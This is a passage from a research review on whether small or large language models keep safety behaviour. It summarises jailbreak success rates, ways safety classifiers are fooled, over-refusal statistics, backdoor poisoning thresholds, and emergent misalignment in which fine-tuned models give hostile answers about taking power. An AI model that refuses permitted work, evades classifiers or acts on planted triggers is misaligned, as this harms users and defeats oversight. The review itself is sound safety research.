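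*aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, where each family shares a design and a fine-tuning method. Scores rose almost in a straight line with size up to roughly 4 billion parameters. The paper suggests that smaller models "may lack the capacity to fully generalize safety principles", which is the opposite of the prediction that limited capacity forces models to generalize. The scores do not establish this explanation, because a model that learned too few concepts in pretraining would produce the same pattern even if it had plenty of room for its safety data. Fine-tuning also mattered more than size in these comparisons. Models built from the same pretrained network but fine-tuned differently often differed more in safety and usefulness than models with entirely separate origins.

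## How safety behaviour carries over to new and hostile requests

Most published comparisons of safety in small and large models use models that differ in much more than size. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent the same hostile prompts to twelve models. Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, gave harmful replies to 25.4% of them, while Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion, did so for 41.0%. Different companies trained these two models on different data, which could explain the gap.

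Comparing models within one family comes closer to isolating the effect of size, but the models can still differ in other ways. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals on 7,664 prompts came from a separate filter that stopped the request before it reached the model. The filter stopped no requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, so comparing the two models' refusal counts would partly measure the effect of the filter.

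### Safety classifiers on unpublished prompts

Some of the best-looking results for small models come from safety classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to label a request or reply as harmful or harmless so that another system can block it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. In two families with two sizes each, the smaller version scored higher. ShieldGemma labelled 62.4% of prompts correctly with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. LlamaGuard 3 labelled 59.9% correctly with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Young suggests that smaller versions may overfit less, as the optimistic view of safety training predicts.

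However, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 64.7%, more than any of these four. The smaller LlamaGuard beat the larger one mainly because it flags more prompts. It caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts, against 21.8% for the larger version, but it also flagged 36% of the harmless ones, against 3%. If harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, the two would score about the same, at 61% and 60%. The smaller ShieldGemma would still score higher than the larger one, at 70% against 64%. But the smaller model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young varied the wording of the instructions, and Young did not repeat that test with the larger version.

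Young also wrote 145 new prompts for the study, which the classifiers could not have met in training. All ten did worse on these than on the 1,300 prompts from published collections, with drops of 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points in the nine cases that Young tabulates. The mix of prompts accounts for part of this. Of the new prompts, 135 are harmful, compared with 800 of the published ones, so a classifier that let everything through would drop from 38% to 7% without having memorized anything. The share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught is a fairer measure, and Young's figures allow a rough estimate of it:

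| Classifier | Parameters | Harmless prompts flagged | Published harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 1 billion | 36% | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 billion | 3% | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 6% | 49% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 4% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 9% | 91% | 30% |

The last column could be off by several points, because it assumes that each classifier handled the ten new harmless prompts as accurately as the older ones.

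The most striking fall was Qwen3Guard's, from 91% to 30%. One possible explanation is that it had memorized the labels of the published prompts, or of close copies, from its training data. Young accepts that this is unproven. The new prompts were also harder to recognize, because many resemble ordinary professional questions.

Memorization does not explain why the larger versions did worse than the smaller ones. Even the smallest of these classifiers could have memorized 1,300 labels. If the larger versions had memorized more of the published prompts, they should have caught more of them, but they caught fewer. On the new harmful prompts, the two versions of ShieldGemma did about equally well.

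### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Other classifiers judge a model's reply instead of the user's request. A reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content, but such examples are very rare in some training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked at WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset with 21,286 replies to harmful requests. It includes 10,651 refusals, all labelled "harmless". A classifier can therefore fit all these refusals with the shortcut that any reply containing a refusal is harmless.

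To test whether classifiers had learned this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to harmful replies without changing the harmful content. For 37.7% of these replies, at least one of three refusal sentences made WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters trained on that dataset, change its verdict to "harmless". With three unrelated sentences, the figure was 0.7%. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe replies changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, hardly more than with unrelated sentences.

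Refusal sentences generally fooled smaller classifiers more often. Feng and colleagues compared two sizes of classifier in each of three families. On average, the smaller version's failure rate was higher by 6.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner (1 versus 8 billion parameters), 7.5 for LlamaGuard 3 (1 versus 8 billion) and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard (0.6 versus 8 billion). Young tested the same LlamaGuard pair, but here the larger version did better.

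A verdict can only change if the classifier flagged the original reply, so a classifier that flags more replies has more verdicts that can change. That cannot explain the gap between the smaller and larger versions of GuardReasoner on WildGuardMix's own test set, because both caught about 75% of the unaltered harmful replies. Adding a refusal sentence at the start changed the smaller version's verdict on 21.7% and the larger version's on 16.0%.

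Limited capacity does not seem to force the shortcut on small classifiers. In seven classifiers, including those with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the researchers suppressed a small set of internal components that contributed to the shortcut, without retraining. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while ordinary detection stayed about as good. Even the smallest classifiers apparently had a better way to judge replies, which the shortcut had been overriding.

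### Over-refusal

If small models learn cruder rules, as the pessimistic prediction holds, over-refusal should fall as models grow. The evidence shows no such pattern.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured refusals of harmless tasks when the prompt gave the model a persona to adopt. On a task about judging offensive language, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters refused 87% of the time, while the newer and smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion refused 23%. Newer Gemma models, by contrast, made more false refusals than older ones. Among the Qwen 1.5 models, the largest, with 32 billion, refused most often. The study concludes that the choice of model matters more than model size. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that parameter count had no effect on refusals, although the model most inclined to refuse was a Llama with only 8 billion.

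Large models vary widely in how often they refuse requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters refused 0.6% of the time and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Some of the prompts are risky, but three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests.

The choice of training replies seems to matter at every model size. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned some models on bare refusals and others on replies that gave the reason for declining but left out the refusal itself. The models trained on reasons answered far more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, and still complied with few harmful ones. The trends were the same in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters as in models with 70 and 72 billion. Explanations made no difference to over-refusal in the earlier experiment with Llama-3-8B,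 possibly because those replies still included a refusal.

### Learning from one broad principle

Over-refusal tests show whether a model's rule is too wide. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether models of different sizes can learn a wide rule at all. They used a variant of RLHF in which a language model, rather than people, compares the replies, guided by written principles. Their principles were all variations on the idea of doing what is best for humanity.

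A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters used these principles to compare pairs of replies to 97,706 questions. The researchers trained preference models of 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on these comparisons and tested whether each would score a harmless answer above one that expressed, for example, a desire for power or a wish not to be shut down. Average performance jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the broad principle appeared to work only at the largest size. An assistant of that size trained with the broad principle was almost as harmless as one trained with a detailed list.

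The smaller preference models learned to recognize plainly harmful replies rather well but failed on the subtler traits, even though a 175-billion-parameter model had supplied their training labels. Lack of storage doesn't explain this failure, because the 97,706 choices would fill only a tiny fraction of even the smallest model's capacity. If limited capacity pushed models towards learning principles, the smaller ones should have done better than the larger ones.

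The breadth of the principle was only part of the difficulty. When Kundu and colleagues wrote separate principles for five specific traits, performance still jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters. With these narrower principles, though, the 52-billion-parameter model handled the simpler traits, such as a desire for survival or power, reasonably well.

*C3AI* (2025), a later study of smaller models, found a similar pattern. Its models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on written principles. They followed specific prohibitions, such as avoiding harmful content, but on abstract principles about ethics and benefiting humanity, their replies beat the original model's in fewer than 35% of comparisons. *C3AI* did not test other sizes. The models in the 2023 experiment are old, so the size at which a broad principle starts to work has probably fallen since. Neither study shows any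 sign that being small helps.

### Hostile prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that produce a harmful reply.

Early studies differed on whether larger models are more robust to attack. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack successfully as they grew, but there was no such trend for plain language models, models that were only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, or a system that generated several replies and filtered them. *HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It did find large differences between families,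 which it attributed to training data and methods.

Pal's 2026 study found a steep trend within families. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts:

| Family | Parameters | Harmful replies to plain requests | Harmful replies to hostile prompts | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
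| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |

The last column shows how many times higher the odds of a harmful reply were with the hostile wording, so that models that started from different levels can be compared. The odds are the number of harmful replies for each reply that is not harmful. For the largest Qwen model, they rose 7.9 times, from about one harmful reply for every 55 that were not harmful to one for every 7. If small models had learned a more general rule than large ones, disguising the same request should have raised their odds less, but it raised them at least as much.

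Across all twelve models, hostile wording raised the odds of failure somewhat more for the smaller ones, but Pal shows that this gap almost disappears under plausible assumptions about the automated judge's errors. The safest reading is that hostile wording raised the odds by roughly the same proportion at every size, and that small models did worse because they were less resistant to begin with.

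The study has several confounds. Pal ran the small models on local hardware with their parameters rounded to 4 bits, but reached the large ones through online services. The settings for choosing each next word also differed, and the Llama models come from two generations. Pal suggests that the conflict with *HarmBench* may arise partly because that benchmark included few models below 7 billion parameters. That can't fully explain it, since the attacks' success rate against Qwen also fell from 51.2% to 12.6% between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The type of attack may matter more, because Pal used fixed prompts rather than adapting them to each model.

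Success rates also varied by subject. The smallest Qwen model gave harmful replies to 88% of hostile prompts about cybercrime, but to 54% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A model that had learned one general rule about harm might do about equally well on both. Pal suggests that safety data may cover cybercrime less densely, although the gap could also come from how the judge scores each subject or how obviously harmful the requests look. The gap was 28 points for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 11 for the Llama model with 70 billion, and 3 for Phi-3.5-mini.

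Larger surveys also show that most small models resist attacks poorly. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters against twelve kinds of attack, counting direct requests as one. Attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 61% of the models, and direct requests alone succeeded more than half the time against 37%. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3 models resisted attacks relatively well, and Wang and colleagues found that robustness depended more on training than on size. Training on more text helped against simple attacks but had no effect on advanced ones. All their models were small, however, so size could still make a larger difference between small and large models. Pal notes that in one model family from this work, direct requests succeeded about four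 times as often with a 1.6-billion-parameter model as with a 12-billion-parameter one.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how much safety eight open models lost under attack:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to hostile versions

The gap averaged 7.6 percentage points across the eight models. For the three smaller models, which have up to 24 billion parameters, it was about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues call this difference between smaller and larger models preliminary. The models come from several families, and the automated judge wrongly flagged 38% of safe replies when checked against human labels.

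### Attacks that work better on larger models

In some results, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable to attack. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, found that among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of one class of attack rose from 33.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 32 billion, with a dip at 14 billion. This is weak evidence that small models are more robust, because the smallest one gave harmful replies to 34.4% of direct requests, so the attack worked no better than asking directly.

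Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide a better case in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They tested what happens when harmful text appears in a model's written reasoning while it works on a harmless question. In all three model families, which together ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest model resisted the harmful text best.

The smallest models were also the most likely to carry on with the harmless question, which suggests that they resisted because the inserted text distracted them less, not because they had a better rule about harm. Harmless text had a similar effect. After a short passage about an unrelated problem, the smallest model in one family solved 1.3 times as many of its original questions as the largest. Larger models were better at identifying such a passage as irrelevant when asked, but they were more likely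 to continue a line of reasoning once it had started.

The advantage also depended on where the attack appeared. When Yang and colleagues put nearly the same text in the user's message, the larger models in the DeepSeek-distilled family resisted it better than the smaller ones. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, even in the same models.

### Safe replies without understanding

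A small model may respond safely to a disguised harmful request because it applies a rule against that kind of harm, or because it failed to understand the request. Most tests score these two cases the same, although failing to understand offers no protection once someone asks more clearly.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how models can look safest in the languages they handle worst. Its main judge marks a reply as safe whenever it finds no harmful help in it, so a misunderstanding or unusable text counts the same as a refusal. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports a related pattern for questions about several images. It compared two models with counterparts given extra reasoning training, and better understanding of the prompts went with more harmful answers. The models in each pair were similar in size, so understanding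 can change the result even when size is similar.

The problem also affects larger models. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies to hostile prompts than to plain ones. The models may have recognized the attacks, failed to follow the altered prompts, or written replies that the judge could not interpret. Maple and colleagues could not tell which, and they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

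Confusion does not reliably keep small models from giving harmful replies either. Pal found that 31.1% of replies from the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters neither clearly refused nor clearly complied, compared with 1.4% from the one with 72 billion. The smaller model still had a much higher rate of harmful replies. Even after Pal subtracted every confused reply from the harmful total, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini had an average harmful reply rate of about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

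Internal measurements may help explain why Phi-3.5-mini held up better than the smallest Qwen model. Pal measured the distance, in standard deviations, between each model's internal activity when it refused and when it complied. In Phi-3.5-mini, the distance fell from 6.8 on plain requests to 4.0 on hostile ones, so the two patterns remained distinct, while in the Qwen model it fell from 1.6 to 0.4 and the patterns nearly merged. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in family as well as size, so it cannot show whether size was the cause.

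Very small models can learn to refuse. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a model of 28 million parameters that writes the first words of a reply before a larger model takes over. The small model explicitly refused 31 of 80 requests that it should not have answered. It declined to explain how to hack into an email account, but began to answer a question about cracking software. A model with a general rule should have treated such similar requests the same way, so this one may have tied its refusals to particular words.

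### A test that would separate the two

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) scores understanding separately from refusal. Besides checking whether a model declines a harmful request, it checks whether the model can identify the action involved and how harmful it is. This gives four outcomes:

| | Model understands the harm | Model does not understand the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Model declines** | Ideal guard | Reflexive refusal |
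| **Model complies** | Alignment gap | Comprehension gap |

In tests with spoken requests, no open model understood more than about half of the harmful ones. Meta's Muse Spark model often refused without understanding the harm, so its refusal rate alone would have overstated its ability to recognize harmful requests.

A model may explain a danger correctly when asked and still not use that knowledge when it acts. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests what models do, pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. In one pair, the harmless task is to pay an authorized invoice and the harmful one is to ask for a bribe. A model that completes the first and declines the second has shown that it could have done the harmful task. Models completed the harmless task in 2,323 pairs, and in 11.2% of those they also took the harmful action. In a further 525 cases, a model did nothing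 harmful but also failed the harmless task, so these cases are not evidence of safety.

The difference could reverse a comparison between sizes. Suppose two models each face 100 such pairs, with both requests in the same disguise. The small model completes 30 of the harmless tasks and, within those 30 pairs, 15 of the harmful ones. The large model completes 90 harmless tasks and, within those 90 pairs, 27 harmful ones. By the usual count, the small model is safer, with a failure rate of 15% against 27%. Among the requests that each model could handle, the small model fails 50% of the time and the large one 30%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) follows the same principle when it counts only the cases that a model got right before the attack.

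Harmless requests can also reveal that a model has learned a crude rule if they share a harmful request's wording, as the dog owner's question about rat poison does. To find out whether the rule extends beyond the training examples, researchers would also have to leave an entire kind of harm out of the safety training and test the model on it.

Testing the claim about size would mean running all of these checks on models of several sizes with the same pretraining text and safety examples. The optimistic prediction is that the smaller models would decline the unfamiliar kind of harm more often than the larger ones, while still completing the harmless twins. None of the size comparisons above combines these controls.

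## How safety behaviour survives later training and compression

Developers often change a model after its safety training. A company may fine-tune it on customer service records or shrink it to fit on a phone. Both changes alter the parameters that produce the model's refusals, although neither is intended to affect refusals.

Two accounts seem to conflict on how a model's size affects what survives later training. In one, a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour, and larger models do so faster. The other, which extends the OLMo experiments on rare rules, predicts that small models lose more because new training overwrites what they learned.

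### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity. They treat the model as a single compressed code for all its training data: a huge pretraining set, a small safety set and any later data. A code with limited room saves the most bits by fitting the largest set well, so the pretraining data take priority over the safety data.

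Their theorem describes what happens when a little new data joins the mix:

damage to the fit on safety data ≈ C · k · damage to the fit on pretraining data

Here k is the volume of pretraining data divided by the volume of safety data, and C is a constant independent of both volumes. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and 85 million tokens of safety examples, k is about 176,000. New data would then damage the fit to the safety examples roughly 176,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text, with the exact figure depending on C. The name elasticity comes from springs. When two springs hang end to end, the same pull stretches the weaker one further, and the smaller dataset corresponds to the weaker spring.

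The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The three datasets must be statistically independent, and the probabilities of their texts must follow the same heavy-tailed curve, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. The new dataset must be much smaller than the safety set, although a company's own records could easily be larger. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another and so favours the most recent.

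The factor k also depends on how the datasets overlap. If they have no texts in common and the model divides its probability among them by volume, adding new data lowers the probability of texts in both older sets by the same proportion. The code for a text from either set then grows by the same number of bits, and k drops out. The measure of fit is also interpreted inconsistently. It subtracts the code length from a constant, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but Ji and colleagues read a rise as damage. The experiments are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the theorem is.

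The theorem also does not imply that larger models are more elastic, because the ratio k compares amounts of data and does not include parameter count. Larger models often train on more text, which would raise k, but a small model trained on the same text would have the same k.

### Did larger models return faster?

In their main experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews or give safe replies, then trained them on a smaller amount of the opposite kind of data. Models given more of the positive or safe training began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pretraining behaviour.

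The study compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The study shows this as curves and leaves a numerical estimate of the size effect to future work. A 72-billion-parameter version also showed elasticity on the film reviews.

Larger models may learn faster from any new examples. When the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones, the larger models again changed back faster. Faster learning can explain this, and so can elasticity if the pretrained model's behaviour lies between the positive and negative extremes. A better test would use new data that pull a model away from both its safety training and its pretraining, because elasticity could not explain why larger models still changed faster, if they did.

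Another experiment avoids the problem by keeping the size fixed. It used versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the versions with more pretraining fell faster. This supports the idea that the volume of pretraining data matters, whatever the effect of size.

A separate measure shows no trend with model size. Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and compared how hard it was to train a model towards an earlier checkpoint's replies and towards a later one's. Training towards the earlier replies was easier in all 27 comparisons. If larger models resisted fine-tuning more, this gap should have been wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, but it was wider in four of the nine matched comparisons and narrower in five.

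### Overridden refusals

Studies from 2026 support part of the elasticity account but suggest that it is incomplete. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that some harmless training examples weaken safety training much more than others. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions, chosen in different ways. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that pull most strongly on the model's parameters, raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2.1% to 18.4%. Training on examples with moderate gradients raised it to only 5.8%.

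The harder examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one, as elasticity predicts. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. But many of these examples had very short answers where the model would have written long ones, so some of the apparent return to pretraining may be a loss of the assistant's usual style. Bach and colleagues tested models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters from different families, so their results don't show whether size matters.

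*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether a return to the old behaviour erases the training in between. It trained Gemma-2-2B in one direction, then in the opposite direction until its behaviour scores returned to their starting level. The probabilities the model gave to the first round's training data still showed traces of that round. The paper calls this compatible with elasticity, a pull towards pretraining, but such a pull cannot by itself explain these traces.

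Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They propose that a model learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, that safety training connects this recognition to a refusal, and that later fine-tuning disturbs the connection. After a small amount of harmless fine-tuning, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

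When the researchers examined a model layer by layer, they found that the signal for refusing still grew toward the output, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the model complied. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Even starting the reply with refusal-like words halved the rate of harmful replies, without changing any parameters.

Such a quick recovery suggests that most of the safety behaviour was still stored in the model. If new training had taken over the capacity that held it, the model would have had to learn the behaviour again from scratch. Both this result and the earlier finding that ten examples can teach a model to refuse imply that the knowledge of harm was already in the model.

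### Where the two accounts differ

The interference account from the OLMo experiments predicts that training on a company's customer service records will erase more of a small model's refusals than of a large one's.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of later training. The size comparison by Ji and colleagues used data that directly opposed the earlier training, while the ordinary text in the OLMo experiments was unrelated to the rare skill. A large model could be well protected against unrelated data and still respond quickly to data that opposes its safety training.

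Elasticity and interference also need different tests. To test elasticity, researchers need to check whether a model moves towards its pretraining behaviour in particular, and whether more pretraining makes it move faster. To test interference, they need to teach models of different sizes the same rare behaviour, give them the same unrelated training, and compare how much of the behaviour survives.

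Some results on forgetting fit both the interference account and elasticity. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that smaller models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress when fine-tuned, while larger models kept more. The paper attributes this to the larger models' greater capacity, as the interference account would. But if elasticity is right, larger models should also hold on to their pretraining more firmly, and the models in this study lost pretraining knowledge, not safety behaviour.

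Other recent studies found little effect of size on forgetting:

- *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models had better general abilities to begin with, but all three gave up old abilities for new ones at a similar rate.
- *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources.
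- *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeated its analysis on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and got the same main findings. Forgetting still occurred, but well-chosen training settings largely prevented it without giving up the new skill.

The last of these is the most relevant to safety because its tests included harmful requests and jailbreaks. Most of the damage appeared in tests where the model had to write a reply, including the safety tests. The learning rate also had a large effect. The paper concludes that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting.

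These models may all be too large to show interference clearly. In the OLMo experiments, the disturbance had almost disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. If safety behaviour follows the same pattern, the difference between models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters could be too small to notice.

### Planted behaviour

Planted behaviours provide a cleaner test of persistence than refusals do. Researchers plant a behaviour by adding training examples that teach a model to do something unusual whenever a particular cue appears. The behaviour is absent from ordinary text, so they know the model learned it from those examples. They can also give the same examples to models of every size.

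Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. At most 0.1% of this text taught an unwanted action. The models then went through ordinary fine-tuning, safety training and practice on computer tasks, none of which contained the planted material. The researchers tested two kinds of cue, one that could occur naturally and one that used a rare string of characters. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted how often the action appeared at least once:

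| Parameters | Natural cue | Rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Even an unlikely action has many chances to appear in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally likely to trigger it, the rates for the natural cue would correspond to about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per attempt. The trend is still steep, and it held in every version of the experiment.

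This is what the interference account predicts, since the models had identical data, the behaviour was rare, and the larger models kept it better. Hu and colleagues also suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training. But the small models may never have learned it as well. The researchers could not measure this properly after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the test format. Once fine-tuning had taught them the format, later training changed little. In the largest model, the rate for the natural cue was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end.

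The results differ when a behaviour is planted in a finished model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), such a behaviour appeared 100% of the time before ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards, it appeared 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so its survival showed no steady trend with size.

A large model's greater capacity could help it keep its refusals through unrelated training, but it could also help the model keep an unwanted behaviour through safety training.

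### How many examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how models of different sizes learn a harmless planted behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a certain phrase. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

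At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to teach the behaviour, but 100 were not. The largest model learned it from a much smaller share of its training data, with the 250 documents making up 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model.

The models differed slightly with 250 documents. In Anthropic's graphs, the model with 600 million parameters learned the behaviour later and less strongly than the larger ones. The phrase raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a model's text is, by about 240 in the smallest model and by at least 400 in the others. A rise of 50 already meant visible damage. With 500 documents, models of different sizes were hard to tell apart.

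This seems to fit the utility theory, in which a larger model has room for features that are rarer in its data, but another result from Souly and colleagues does not. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. Within each size, success still depended mainly on the number of planted documents, not their share, whereas the theory predicts that the share should matter when size is fixed. The theory describes the outcome of training when features compete for limited room, and a single simple behaviour may take too little room for that competition to matter.

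Older studies planted behaviours during fine-tuning and mostly found that larger models learned them more readily. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) compared models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, each given 100 planted examples. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the smallest. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found the same trend in most of the model families it tested, but the opposite in Gemma-2.

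Souly and colleagues did not test whether their planted behaviours survive safety training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and others in which larger models were more likely to keep planted behaviours, though those behaviours did not come from pretraining.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also teach a model more than its trainers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile answers, including some about taking over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

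Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences on subjects such as power and deception. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two copies measured how far the insecure code had spread misbehaviour. They ran each open model twice. Five of the 12 showed a statistically significant effect at least once:

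| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 across all 13 models. It rose to 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. All 12 models in the medical experiment, including the smaller ones, became significantly misaligned. This test was easier to fail because bad medical advice is already close to the questions about harm.

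Factors other than size also mattered. The average effect was about twice as strong in DeepSeek-V3.1 as in its base version, which has the same number of parameters. Models that behaved better at the start also tended to decline more, even after the researchers controlled for size. The models came from four families, and the largest ones account for most of the correlation.

Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier studies with mixed results. One study trained two Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. The 32-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Another study covered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant.

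The broad behaviour may be easier to learn than the narrow one because it follows a shorter rule. To write insecure code but behave well elsewhere, a model needs a rule like "cause harm, but only in code". The rule "cause harm" fits the training examples equally well, and the model gets no reward in training for learning the limit. The shorter rule is easy to learn only for a model that already has a general concept of harm. Larger models tend to have more such concepts, which could explain why they generalize the behaviour more broadly.

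The timing of the effect complicates this explanation. In most of the affected runs with insecure code, models became broadly misaligned after they had mastered the task. On average, a model had learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping training early often prevented it. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness separately, and in two runs it declined while the model was still learning the task, as one would expect if the model had learned something like "be deceptive" and applied it to code.

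*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found it harder to separate the narrow task from the broad misalignment. Misalignment usually grew as prediction error on the narrow training data fell. The paper tested 29 learning schedules with one model and one kind of data, and none improved behaviour outside the narrow task while keeping the error similar or lower. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because a model's prediction error can keep falling as the model grows more confident, long after its score on the task has levelled off.

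A small model's narrower generalization can protect it from harmful later training. Training Claude on reasons and advice spread good behaviour to unfamiliar situations, and training the largest open models on insecure code spread bad behaviour. A model that generalizes more narrowly would probably benefit less from the first kind of training and be harmed less by the second.

### Rounding and pruning a finished model

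Compression by rounding or pruning changes a model without training it further. A compressed large model may take up the same space as a small one, but it was trained at its full size.

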